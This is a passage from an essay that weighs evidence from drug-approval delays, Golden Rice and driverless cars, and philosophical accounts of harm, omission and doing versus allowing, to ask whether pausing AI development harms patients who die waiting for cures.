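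The upper limit on harm may be too low, because it counts deaths from reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Two other assumptions push the limit up: that faster approval was to blame for every withdrawn drug, and that none of those drugs helped anyone. For the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, the reports gave 1,349 deaths from heart attacks. In a more reliable study, published in *The Lancet* in 2005, Graham and colleagues compared patients on Vioxx with patients on other painkillers at the same American health provider. They estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, of which 44 per cent were fatal.

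That would mean Vioxx caused at least 38,000 deaths. At about 16 years lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used for Vioxx, the total would be more than 600,000 life-years, twice their highest estimate of the total gain from faster approval. An FDA official objected that the death estimate came from a mathematical model and its assumptions. It is also unclear whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx, and if not, the deaths can't be attributed to speed. Even so, anyone adding up the benefits of speed has to allow for the possibility that a single rare mistake does more harm than years of good decisions do good.

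The deadlines may have caused mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes a 2008 study by Harvard professor Daniel Carpenter, who found more safety problems in drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. The FDA pointed out errors in his data. He corrected them, said the agency's own records also contained errors, and maintained his conclusion. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline (about 13 drugs) later had severe safety problems. With so few cases, reclassifying even a few could change the result noticeably.

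Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern with a larger set of measures, including safety alerts and withdrawals. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. For example, difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more trouble later. The link is therefore uncertain. If it is real, it is evidence against rushing to meet a deadline, but a review that finishes early could still be safe. A law that gave officials a fixed number of days to test each AI model might create the same rush.

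*Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The disease was killing large numbers of people, so each month gained was worth far more than it is for most drugs.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates that the delay in introducing the rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India over roughly a decade.

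"The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition" mainly tries to explain why the approval of Golden Rice in India was delayed. Its model treats approval as an option that a government can use now or keep for later. If approval is hard to reverse and new information is coming, it can make sense to wait even when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Working backwards from the delay, the paper calculates that India's government must have thought the costs were at least $199 million a year for waiting to be reasonable. The paper presents this figure as an indication of how much economic power the opponents of Golden Rice had.

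The 1.4 million life-years include years of healthy life lost to blindness and illness, as well as years lost to early death. If all of them came from the deaths of young children who would each have lived another 65 years, the toll would be about 22,000 children. That is terrible, but it is far below the "millions of lives" that *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, a Scientific American opinion piece that cites the study, said the rice was ready to start saving worldwide.

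The estimate depends on the rice having been ready since the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied rice growing in the Philippines, dispute this. They argue that breeders were still struggling to put the new trait into varieties that grew well enough for farmers to want them, and that opponents had little to do with the delay. If they are right, the model fails, because it uses the lack of planting as evidence that the government saw high costs, and nobody would have grown unfinished rice whatever the government thought.

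Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) responded to critics and kept their main conclusion, though they described it as the loss of millions of healthy life-years to "misguided regulations". Rules on field trials can slow breeding, so a crop may be unfinished partly because of regulation. But to measure that effect, we would need to know how much sooner breeders would have finished under looser rules, and we can't work that out from the date when the rice was first "available".

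The obstacle to Golden Rice has since become easier to identify. The Philippines approved the crop for commercial planting in 2021, but an appeals court there revoked the permit in April 2024 after farmers and environmental groups sued. An estimate of the harm from that ruling would be more reliable than one for India in the 2000s, if it used measured yields and accounted for how many children would have eaten the rice.

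AI forecasts can go wrong in the same way as the Indian estimate. A laboratory demonstration isn't a finished product, and if critics and engineering problems both delay the product, critics caused only part of the delay. A company may also have an incentive to blame regulation when its product wasn't ready.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a form of AI, so they make the closest comparison. Unlike the rice, they also raise the question of whether to wait for a safer version, because an early one may kill people whom a later one would not. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published by RAND, an American research institute, summarises a 2017 study by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. Kalra and Groves compared letting people buy driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per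 cent safer.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* modeled 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars would arrive, spread and improve. Over 15 years, introducing them early saved thousands of lives in nearly all the scenarios, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, it could save hundreds of thousands. RAND found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long run, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

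About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If cars that were 10 per cent safer did all the driving, they would save about 3,500 people a year, or 105,000 over 30 years, and in practice they would do only a small part of the driving at first. So most of the largest totals, such as half a million lives, must come from cars that are much safer than that. If cars that were 90 per cent safer did all the driving, they would save about 31,700 people a year and take nearly 16 years to save half a million.

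The large totals therefore depend on early cars improving faster because they are on the road, as RAND's researchers say. This is plausible, since the cars would meet more unusual situations. But if engineers could learn nearly as much from simulations and small test fleets, waiting would delay the safest cars by much less, and the benefit of going early would be closer to the few thousand lives a year from the 10 per cent improvement.

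Early crashes could also slow the adoption of driverless cars. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later stopped funding its driverless taxis. Other companies carried on, so the damage to the industry was limited. But anyone weighing early introduction has to count the delay that follows when the public or a regulator loses confidence.

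RAND had to assume how safe the cars would be, but now there are crash records. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. It reports a reduction in crashes that injure people much larger than the 10 per cent RAND assumed. This is better evidence of a benefit than there is for most predictions about AI.

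The comparison has limits. Waymo's own researchers have done much of the research. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, while driverless companies have to report theirs, so researchers must estimate how many human crashes are missing. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. That is the right comparison if a Waymo replaces an average driver, but it overstates Waymo's safety advantage if the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver and automatic braking. Finally, the data are better evidence about injuries than about deaths. About one person dies for every 85 million miles Americans drive, so a fleet has to cover that distance many times before anyone can compare death rates with confidence.

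Waymo spent years testing with human safety drivers on board and then expanded from city to city, an approach that differed from both of the policies RAND compared. This slow start on real roads gave Waymo much of the experience that RAND expected from early sales, while exposing far fewer people to the first versions. When developers can release an AI system in stages, doing so may be better than either releasing it fully now or waiting until it is nearly perfect.

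### What makes an estimate credible

The timolol estimate for 1981 is the most convincing of these. The drug already existed, a trial had measured how many deaths it prevented, and there was one identifiable obstacle, a single agency's pending decision. Each of the weaker estimates lacks at least one of these conditions. Golden Rice may not have been a finished product. RAND had no measured benefit to work from in 2017. Gieringer's total for all drugs can't separate delays caused by the FDA from delays caused by doctors, and the FDA's delays were short for most of the drugs he counted.

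Some current AI tools could meet all three conditions. If a city refuses to let driverless taxis operate, and the same taxis have a good record in similar cities nearby, we can estimate how many injuries the refusal causes. The estimate would depend on how many people would use the taxis and how they would otherwise travel. The harm from delaying medical software is harder to estimate. Software that finds more tumours in scans exists and has a measurable effect, but finding more tumours doesn't always save lives, so a study has to follow patients long enough to see whether fewer die. And if a hospital has bought the software but can't find staff to run it, regulation isn't causing the delay.

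General-purpose models meet fewer of the conditions. Millions of people use them, and some ask about symptoms that turn out to be serious. To estimate the lives saved, we would need to compare these users with similar people who didn't ask, and subtract those whom bad advice harmed. Even a good estimate for an existing model wouldn't be enough to work out the harm from a six-week delay to the next one, since patients can go on using the old one. That harm depends on how much better the new model is at the tasks that matter to patients.

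For systems that nobody has built, at most one condition holds. It may be clear who is causing the delay, as when a company postpones a training run or a government orders a halt, but there is no product and no measured benefit. Accelerationists can fairly reply that every technology was once in this position. If we counted only the deaths we could measure, delaying something new would always look harmless, which is the mistake critics accuse the FDA of making.

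By Gieringer's figures, a one-year delay to all the important drugs that appeared between 1950 and 1977 would have caused 100,000 to 204,000 additional American deaths. For someone who expects AI to do as much for medicine as those drugs did, that range is a reasonable starting point for estimating the deaths from a one-year delay to AI, before adjusting for today's larger population and for treatments that would arrive without AI. AI might do more than antihypertensives, antibiotics and the polio vaccine did together, but a much larger estimate would need support for that beyond the record of those drugs.

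## Does delaying a cure harm the people who die waiting?

Suppose a new cancer drug would have reached patients in March 2030, but a pause in AI development delays it until March 2031. Helen, who has the cancer it treats, dies in October 2030. With the drug, she would have lived another eight years. It isn't obvious that the pause harmed her, because it didn't give her the cancer.

The pause harmed Helen according to the account of harm that philosophers discuss most. This *counterfactual comparative account* holds that an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen than she is as a result of it. In the closest world without the pause,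 the drug presumably arrives in March 2030 and Helen lives until 2038. The pause therefore harms her and everyone else the earlier drug would have saved. Anyone who accepts this account can infer harm directly from the lost years of life, provided those years would have been worth living.

"Overall" means that every effect of the pause on Helen counts. If an AI accident would have killed her in June 2030 without the pause, then the pause benefited her by giving her four more months, even though it also delayed her drug. So to tell whether a pause harmed a particular patient, we need to know both how it affected her treatment and what else would have happened to her without it.

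The account has a problem when something else would have caused the same delay. Suppose the company postpones the drug voluntarily, a week before parliament would have ordered it to. If the company had gone ahead, Helen would still have died in October, so its decision didn't leave her worse off and, on this account, didn't harm her. Parliament didn't harm her either, because it never acted. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. One solution, proposed by Neil Feit, is that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone. That would fit a slowdown that many companies and officials contribute to, but it gives no easy way to divide the blame among them.

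### A gift withheld

The philosopher Ben Bradley made another objection famous in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. But Batman only failed to benefit him, and the account seems not to distinguish the two. The delay of Helen's drug might also be a failure to benefit her rather than a harm.

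Whether the pause counts as harm matters because most people think that harming someone needs a stronger justification than not helping them. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* points out that harm is central to moral principles such as the doctrine of doing and allowing. Those behind the pause need a strong justification if it harms Helen, but a modest reason may be enough if it only fails to benefit her.

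According to de Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but thinks that omissions and pre-emption refute it. He finds the rival accounts no better, describes the subject as "a mess", and suggests that moral philosophers stop relying on the concept of harm. We could follow his advice in Helen's case by saying that she lost eight years because of the pause, then asking who could have prevented that and whether they should have. This would leave out the accusation that the word "harm" carries, but nothing important about her death.

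Some defenders of the counterfactual account accept its verdict on Batman. Feit argues that failures to benefit are harms, and Justin Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), denies any deep difference between harming and failing to benefit. On this view, the claim that Helen is harmed is true but much less serious. If Batman harms Robin by keeping his own golf clubs, then we all harm people every day by spending money on ourselves, and usually nobody objects. An accelerationist can't use this broad sense of "harm" to establish that a pause harms patients and then rely on the ordinary, narrower sense to condemn the pause.

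Klocksiem has since offered a new solution, but Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) reject that one too in *Doing Harm*, and the problem is still open.

### Making people worse off, or letting them be

Purves (2019), in *Harming as making worse off*, tries to fix the account by adding a condition. He compares Batman's case with one in which Batman delivers the clubs and the Joker steals them from Robin's porch. Robin ends up without clubs in both cases, but only the Joker seems to harm him. Purves argues that the Joker *makes* Robin as badly off as he is, whereas Batman merely *allows* it. On this view, an event harms someone only if she would have been better off without it and it makes her as well or badly off as she is.

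To separate making from allowing, Purves borrows from the philosopher Fiona Woollard. Roughly, an act makes something happen if an unbroken chain of positive facts leads from one to the other, as when a bowler rolls a ball and the pins fall. It also matters whose resources are involved, since someone who withdraws her own usually just allows what follows. A company that keeps its own drug in the laboratory for another year would then allow Helen to die without harming her, and a thief who took the dose from her bedside would harm her. (A law that stops a willing company from selling the drug is harder to place.)

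Johansson and Risberg had earlier replied to Purves with a story about two sets of golf clubs. Batman gives Robin the good set and keeps the excellent one. Otherwise, he would have given Robin the excellent set. Robin's level of well-being results from the gift, but it would have been higher without it. Purves's account therefore implies that Batman harms Robin by giving him the clubs, though he wouldn't have harmed him by keeping both sets.

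The same thing happens with medicine. Suppose the company has two versions of the drug. One would give Helen five more years, and the other would give her eight but has side effects nobody yet understands. In March 2030 it releases the first, and if it hadn't, it would have released the second. On Purves's account, the company harms Helen by giving her five years. If it had released neither, it would only have failed to benefit her. Applied to AI, this account would wrongly imply that a developer that releases a safer, weaker model harms the people it helps, while one that releases nothing harms nobody.

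In their second story, Batman throws a dart, and Robin gets $100,000 if it hits the board, $101,000 if it hits a thin ring around the board, and nothing if it misses both. The ring is too thin to aim at. Batman hits the board, but if he hadn't, he would have aimed at it, missed, and hit the ring by accident. Purves's account and the original counterfactual account both imply that Batman harmed Robin, even though hitting the board was the best thing he could have done for him. Some claims about lost medical progress have this form. If a faster AI programme would have found a cure only by an accident that nobody could have planned, it is strange to accuse the people who chose a slower programme of harming patients.

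These cases refute Purves's definition, but causing harm may still differ morally from allowing it. They suggest that any moral difference lies in how people bring harm about and doesn't belong in the definition of harm.

### Why a cancer drug isn't a set of golf clubs

The counterfactual account treats Robin, who was fine without his clubs, and Helen, who was dying, as people who could have been better off. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, argues that such comparisons miss what harm is. For her, harm is a condition, such as pain, disease or disability, that puts a person's body or circumstances at odds with her will. Death is the extreme case because it ends her ability to will anything. Shiffrin holds that preventing and relieving such conditions generally matters more than providing benefits of a similar size, and often more than providing larger ones.

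On Shiffrin's account, Helen's cancer harms her whether or not anyone could have treated it. The drug would have relieved a harm, so people who describe the pause as merely withholding a benefit understate what she lost. This is a better argument for medical AI than the counterfactual account provides, and it extends to ageing, since Shiffrin doesn't think a condition matters less because it is natural or universal. The philosopher Frances Kamm worries that such an account counts too many things as harms. But Shiffrin's account does little to show that delaying AI's other promised benefits is harmful. If a pause makes comfortable people wait another year for cheaper goods or better entertainment, it only withholds benefits from them.

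Even on this account, it was the cancer that put Helen in a harmful condition, so we still need a reason to say that the pause harmed her. Shiffrin suggests one in a footnote, where she writes that it is plausible to say I harm you if I could easily relieve your suffering and don't. Because of the word "easily", this applies well to a pharmacist who refuses to hand over a finished drug, but not to a developer who could speed up the drug only by skipping tests on a powerful AI system.

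### Her death and who is responsible for it

Suffering a harm is different from being harmed by somebody. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh gives the example of Ann, who throws a stone and breaks Bob's nose. The broken nose is the harm, and Ann's throw counts as harming Bob because it is related to the broken nose in the right way. In another example, Cesar takes a pill that makes him feel better for a while. When it wears off, his well-being drops and he suffers a harm, but the pill didn't harm him, because it caused only the improvement.

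Helen's death is a terrible harm to her on almost any account, and it would have been just as great a harm if an avalanche had killed her. To say that the people behind the pause harmed her, we have to show that they are connected to her death in the right way, and we can't show that by pointing to the size of her loss. Some of the online dispute over the word "harm" arises because one side is talking about the loss and the other about responsibility.

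Causing a harm may sometimes be right. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a patient's life does nothing wrong, even though, on Shiffrin's view, she inflicts a harm. A pause that delayed Helen's drug to prevent something worse might be justified in a similar way. But it would be harder to justify, because the surgeon's patient benefits from the operation, whereas Helen dies and most of the protection goes to other people.

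### The gardener and the Queen

The people behind a pause are connected to Helen's death mainly by what doesn't happen. Nobody trains the model, so nobody finds the drug and no doctor prescribes it. Philosophers call these non-events omissions and disagree about whether omissions can cause anything.

In a standard example, a gardener goes away during a drought and lets the plants die. His failure to water them seems to have killed them. Queen Elizabeth II didn't water them either, and they would have lived if she had, but nobody thinks she killed them. (*Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) uses George Bush instead of the Queen, and *Absence and Abnormality* uses Jeff Bezos.) If failing to act causes whatever acting would have prevented, the gardener and the Queen are equally to blame, and if omissions never cause anything, neither is to blame.

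McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, looks for a way to count the gardener's failure to water the plant as a cause of its death without also counting the Queen's. Picking whoever was most likely to water the plant doesn't work. Suppose that Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water a friend's plant and never means to, while a neighbour very nearly drops by and waters it. The neighbour was more likely to water it, but Larry's failure killed the plant. Moral duty doesn't work either, since an alarm clock that fails to ring can make someone late, and clocks have no duties.

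Her own proposal is that an omission causes an outcome when the missing event would have prevented it and it would have been *normal* for that event to do so. By "normal" she means supposed to happen, rather than likely to happen. Gardeners are supposed to water plants, clocks to ring and hearts to pump blood. Any one standard is enough, whether it comes from a promise, a job, a design, biology or just a habit. No such standard applied to the Queen and the plants.

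On McGrath's proposal, whether an omission causes something depends on what was supposed to happen. This may seem odd, since we usually think of causation as a feature of the physical world, and McGrath grants that her proposal might only describe when people are willing to call an omission a cause. There is fairly good evidence that it does describe this. Henne and colleagues told 58 Americans about an invented ball game in which a player doesn't warn his teammate about an opponent, who then knocks the teammate out. When the rules allowed the player to speak, 21 of 29 people agreed that his silence caused this, compared with 7 of 29 when the rules forbade it. In a second experiment, a machine broke down for lack of oil, and almost everyone said that the woman who was supposed to oil it had caused the breakdown. When a colleague was her official backup, 92 per cent said the same of the colleague,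 compared with 21 per cent when the colleague was not.

The samples were small and online, and the stories were invented, but the differences are large. These results suggest that people who disagree about whether a pause caused Helen's death may agree on all the facts and differ over what AI developers are supposed to do.

### Is anyone entitled to the fastest possible AI?

McGrath's proposal helps the accelerationist. She describes a man, Alan, who hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant. One week he forgets, and the plant dies. She counts his failure as a cause of its death because his habit had set a standard, although he never owed the plant anything. An AI company's habits could set a standard too. If a company has released a stronger model every few months, and drug researchers have come to plan around this, then a sudden six-month halt breaks a pattern, as Alan did. On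 McGrath's view, the halt could be among the causes of later deaths.

But a habit makes only the usual pace the standard, and hesitation is measured against the fastest possible pace. No company has ever developed AI as fast as it could have, because all of them spend time on testing, security and products that have nothing to do with medicine. Alan's habit also doesn't show that anyone was entitled to his help. Entitlements usually come from commitments or rules, such as a promise, a contract, a professional duty or a law. A patient is entitled to a place in a drug trial if her hospital has promised her one. A drug company that pays the FDA's fees can expect a decision by the deadline the agency agreed to. Helen had no such claim on a laboratory to build a model that didn't yet exist.

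An accelerationist can answer that Helen isn't claiming anyone's labour, only asking that nobody stop the people who want to develop the drug. This is a much better argument, and most of us expect others to leave willing helpers alone. But we also expect helpers not to put us in serious danger along the way, and the fastest possible development would leave out the checks that protect us. At most, people are entitled to development as fast as reasonable safety allows. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast that is, so the accelerationist can't assume an answer in order to show that a pause does harm.

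The same arrival date for a cure can count as a harm or a benefit, depending on the baseline, which is the situation we compare it with. If treatments able to prevent a tenth of all deaths arrive in 2033, they might otherwise have arrived in 2030 without any precautions, in 2032 at the industry's usual pace, or in 2045 without AI. With 62 million deaths a year, the delay formula gives 18.6 million more deaths than if they had arrived in 2030, 6.2 million more than in 2032, and 74.4 million fewer than in 2045.

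The philosopher Alastair Norcross concludes from the general problem of baselines that an act is only ever better or worse than some particular alternative, and that no act really harms anyone. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, disagrees and defends the standard account, which compares any single decision with what would have happened without it. That account provides no definite baseline for "hesitation" in general, so anyone who claims that hesitation kills has to specify the alternative they are comparing it with.

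Another candidate is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. By this baseline, a laboratory that helps to find Helen's drug a year late harms nobody by the delay, because patients are better off than if it had done nothing. A government that bans the work does harm patients, because the laboratory would have gone ahead if the government had done nothing. But Johansson and Risberg give a counterexample in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*. Alexandra kicks Brianna and also sings her a song that she enjoys a great deal. If Alexandra had done nothing to her, Brianna would have missed the song and been worse off, so by this baseline the kick doesn't harm her. A drug company could excuse a contaminated batch in the same way, by pointing out that its other batches had prolonged the patients' lives.

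### People conceived after the delay

Helen was alive before the pause began, so we can compare her life with the life she would have had without it. A long delay makes this comparison impossible for more and more people. Each of us came from one particular egg and sperm, and if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A ban on advanced AI lasting several decades would change who survives, who meets whom and when couples have children. Eventually, most people born under the ban would not have existed without it.

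Suppose Daniel is born in 2050, twenty years into such a ban, and dies at 40 of a disease that AI would have cured. His mother met his father after her first husband died of cancer. Faster AI would have saved her first husband, so without the ban Daniel would never have existed. If his 40 years were worth having, it is hard to say that the ban left him worse off. Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

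Gardner (2014) compares two children in equally poor health. Alex would have been healthy if someone hadn't induced his illness. Billy is ill because his mother selected an embryo that would have poor health. If she hadn't, she would have had a different child or none, and Billy would not have existed. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally, because they hold that an action harms someone only if it leaves him worse off in some respect than he would otherwise have been, a condition that only Alex meets.

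The problem hardly affects short delays. Nearly everyone who would die during a one-year pause is already alive, and the same is true of a ten-year pause, apart from children who would be born and die during it. The problem affects the very large death tolls that people attribute to a permanent ban, because most of those deaths would be among people not yet conceived. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, can't simply add those deaths to the harm, but someone who takes an impersonal view can still say that the ban made the world worse because the lives in it are shorter than those it could have contained.

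Shiffrin's account avoids part of the difficulty because it counts Daniel's disease as a harmful condition regardless of who else might have existed in his place. He has as strong a reason as Helen to want it cured. But Shiffrin would still need to explain how the ban harmed Daniel, since he would never have lived without it.

On the counterfactual account, the parliament that passed the ban in 2030 didn't harm Daniel, because it didn't leave him worse off, but a later parliament could harm him by keeping the ban. Suppose that in 2085, when he is 35, parliament votes to keep it, and that lifting it would have led to a cure within four years. Daniel already exists by then, and without that vote he would have lived, so the vote harms him just as the pause harmed Helen.

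## Is blocking a technology closer to killing or to failing to rescue?

In 2026 Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and two commenters argued about whether a legally required pause in AI development would harm patients. One of them, who favours acceleration, compared a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. If the surgeon has to stop operating and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient, and the commenter thought a government does the same to sick people when it forces AI companies to stop. The commenter distinguished this from merely choosing not to advance medicine.

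A critic replied that the disease kills these patients. People can sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but they can't sue a scientist who retires a year before she would have found the cure, or an agency that refuses her a grant. The critic conceded that anyone who dies suffers a harm, and objected mainly to the claim that regulation would "cause grave harm". The critic thought this wording put an extra burden of justification on supporters of regulation, and preferred to say that regulation has a cost in lives.

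Blaming the disease for the deaths is a weak defence, just as someone who tied up a lifeguard couldn't excuse himself by blaming the water for a drowning. The retired scientist is a poor comparison because she withholds only her own work, whereas a ban stops other people's. But the example of the gunman leaves out his reasons. The surgeon he stops threatens nobody, while the dispute about AI is largely over whether its developers threaten people. The commenter who proposed the example admitted elsewhere in the discussion that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

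### Doing harm and allowing it

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Fiona Woollard illustrates the distinction between doing and allowing harm with a rescue worker who is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free Charlie, the other two will die, so it is permissible for her to drive on. But if the boulder is blocking the road and she can get through only by pushing it towards Charlie, it seems wrong to push it, although in both cases two men live and one dies.

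The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person affects the sequence of events that leads to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* summarises her account. A person does harm by starting the sequence, or by keeping it going when it would have stopped. A person allows harm by failing to stop the sequence, or by removing an obstacle that would have stopped it. A pause in AI doesn't start a patient's cancer, and at most removes something that would have ended it. So on Foot's account, even a total ban would allow deaths rather than cause them.

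Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. His best-known example is a pair of drowning cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith.

Warren Quinn argues that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much justification an act needs, and that an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing. The police need less reason than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, but breaking in for no good reason is at least as bad when they do it. If Quinn is right, an official who delays a cure out of spite may be as wicked as a killer, but an official who delays it to prevent an accident still needs much less justification than someone who kills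 the same number of people to prevent it.

### Taking away the net

A ban on AI is hard to classify because the government acts on the rescuers but leaves the patients as they are. McMahan (1993) studied such cases in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. In his main example, a person jumps from a burning building towards a free-standing net that a firefighter has put below. In one version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to a different building to catch two people. The jumper dies in both versions, but McMahan thinks the enemy kills him and the firefighter only lets him die.

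He concludes that taking away protection counts as letting someone die if the person who takes it away also provided it, and if it either needs something more from that person or is not yet working. Otherwise, it counts as doing harm.

Woollard tests whether the enemy's malice explains the difference by giving the person who moves the net the same motive each time, to save his wife. In her view, he merely lets the jumper die and does nothing wrong if the net is his own, but he does harm and acts wrongly if it belongs to the jumper. Ownership therefore seems to matter. But many people would call it murder if he moved his own net only because the heat might damage its expensive frame, but not if he had just refused to bring it. Woollard thinks they are responding to a separate distinction, between acting and not acting.

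*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that ownership brings a moral judgement into what was meant to be a factual test. Resources properly belong to someone if he may rightfully use them, so McMahan seems to call some withdrawals "letting die" because he already thinks them permissible. The paper proposes instead that you let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision. By this test, anyone who unplugs a working respirator causes the patient's death, whoever owns the machine.

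This test favours the accelerationist, since AI companies would have carried on if the government had made no decision. But the two philosophers also deny that causing a death is in itself harder to justify than letting one happen. Someone who accepts their whole position can say that a ban causes deaths, but can't say that this in itself makes the ban harder to justify than letting those deaths happen.

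Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, argues that preventing someone from being saved is a third category, distinct from both killing and letting die. Suppose a car is rolling towards a cliff with a man inside, and a woman kicks away the rock that would have stopped it. If she had pushed the car, she would have killed him. By kicking away the rock, she prevented him from being saved, which Hanser considers a way of doing harm but morally on a par with letting him die.

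He suggests that this category could explain a puzzle about gunfire. A man being shot at in a crowd may duck, even if the bullet then hits the person behind him, but he may not grab that person and use her as a shield. Ducking prevents his body from saving her, while using her as a shield kills her.

Hanser's comparison with letting die holds only if other things are equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks preventing a rescue is worse than letting someone die if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the person who interferes. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think we must sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. In surveys, Barry and others found that the public also treats removing a barrier as a separate category.

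This middle position seems to fit a ban on AI best. Removing a barrier can count as killing, as when a hangman opens the trapdoor under an innocent man. But Samuel Rickless points out that nothing threatened that man until the hangman acted, whereas cancer patients are already in danger when a ban begins.

Either label should be used with caution. McMahan himself suspects that the intuitions behind the distinction are less well grounded than one could wish. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues suggest that people's moral opinion of an act influences whether they describe it as doing or allowing. Someone already outraged by a pause may therefore call it killing, and then use that label to justify the outrage.

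### Whose rescue is it, and has it begun?

A researcher who retires early withdraws help that was hers to give and hadn't yet reached anybody. By McMahan's test, she at most lets patients die. This holds even if people had come to expect her help. Quinn describes a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. The man allows the death but doesn't kill his neighbour.

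It matters whether the rescue has begun. The critic on LessWrong pointed out that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient, even though nobody forced him to leave. He has already cut her open, and another surgeon might have operated if he hadn't taken her on. A researcher who leaves in the middle of a drug trial and takes the dosing records with her would be in a similar position. Jacob Coxon had no patients depending on him in this way when he quit Anthropic.

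A company that delays its own model is like a firefighter who keeps his net in the van, because the net is his and isn't protecting anyone yet. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already use is more serious. If the model runs on the company's computers, it still needs the company's resources, so by McMahan's test withdrawing it only lets patients die, though it may break a contract. If a hospital has bought a copy for its own machines and the company disables it remotely, the company is more like someone who takes the jumper's own net.

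A state that bans everyone's AI models is blocking other people's help, not only withholding its own. Frances Kamm argues that letting someone die is easier to excuse than killing partly because the victim loses only the life he would have had with the agent's help. Under a ban, patients lose the life they would have had with somebody else's help, which the surgeon example correctly reflects.

But Hanser adds that nobody can prevent a rescue unless one was about to happen. A ban on selling a finished cancer drug clearly meets this condition. A ban on training a larger model stops something that might have led researchers to a promising molecule, which might then have passed its trials. The longer and less certain this chain is, the less the ban resembles stopping an operation.

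An accelerationist could reply that it shouldn't matter how far off the cure is. Someone who blows up the only factory due to make a vaccine next year prevents people from being saved, even though no dose exists yet. That is right, but here we know that the vaccine works and that the factory would have made it. The judgment should therefore depend on how likely the rescue was to succeed. Since a ban affects millions of patients, it may be nearly certain that some of them would have lived, even if nobody can say which research project would have saved them.

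The use of force matters less than the surgeon example suggests. The gunman wrongs both the surgeon and the patient, and a government that bans AI owes a justification to both developers and patients. But if the gunman had bribed the surgeon to go home, the patient would still have died. Likewise, if a government paid every laboratory to stop, developers would have less to complain about than under a ban, but patients would have the same complaint.

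### When the rescuer endangers someone else

In one of Foot's cases, we are driving a jeep to save five people from a rising tide when we hear of one person who needs rescuing somewhere else. We can't save everyone, so we may leave him and drive on. In another, the one person is trapped on the narrow road ahead, and we can reach the five only by driving over him. Foot thinks we must not do that, even though the five will drown.

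In a variation of this case, a woman by the roadside sees the jeep heading for the trapped man and lowers a barrier. The jeep stops, and the five drown. Preventing this rescue was terrible if we only count deaths, but she doesn't seem to have wronged the five. The driver had no right to run the man over, so they had no right to a rescue that required it. Most of us would take the same view of a nurse who stops a surgeon from killing one patient to give his organs to five others.

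The five have done nothing wrong, though, and she should hinder their rescue as little as she can. If someone could free the man in two minutes, she should let the jeep through once the road is clear. If there is another road, she shouldn't block that one too. Similarly, a pause that continued after the danger had passed, or that covered harmless software for reading scans, could wrong the patients who were waiting.

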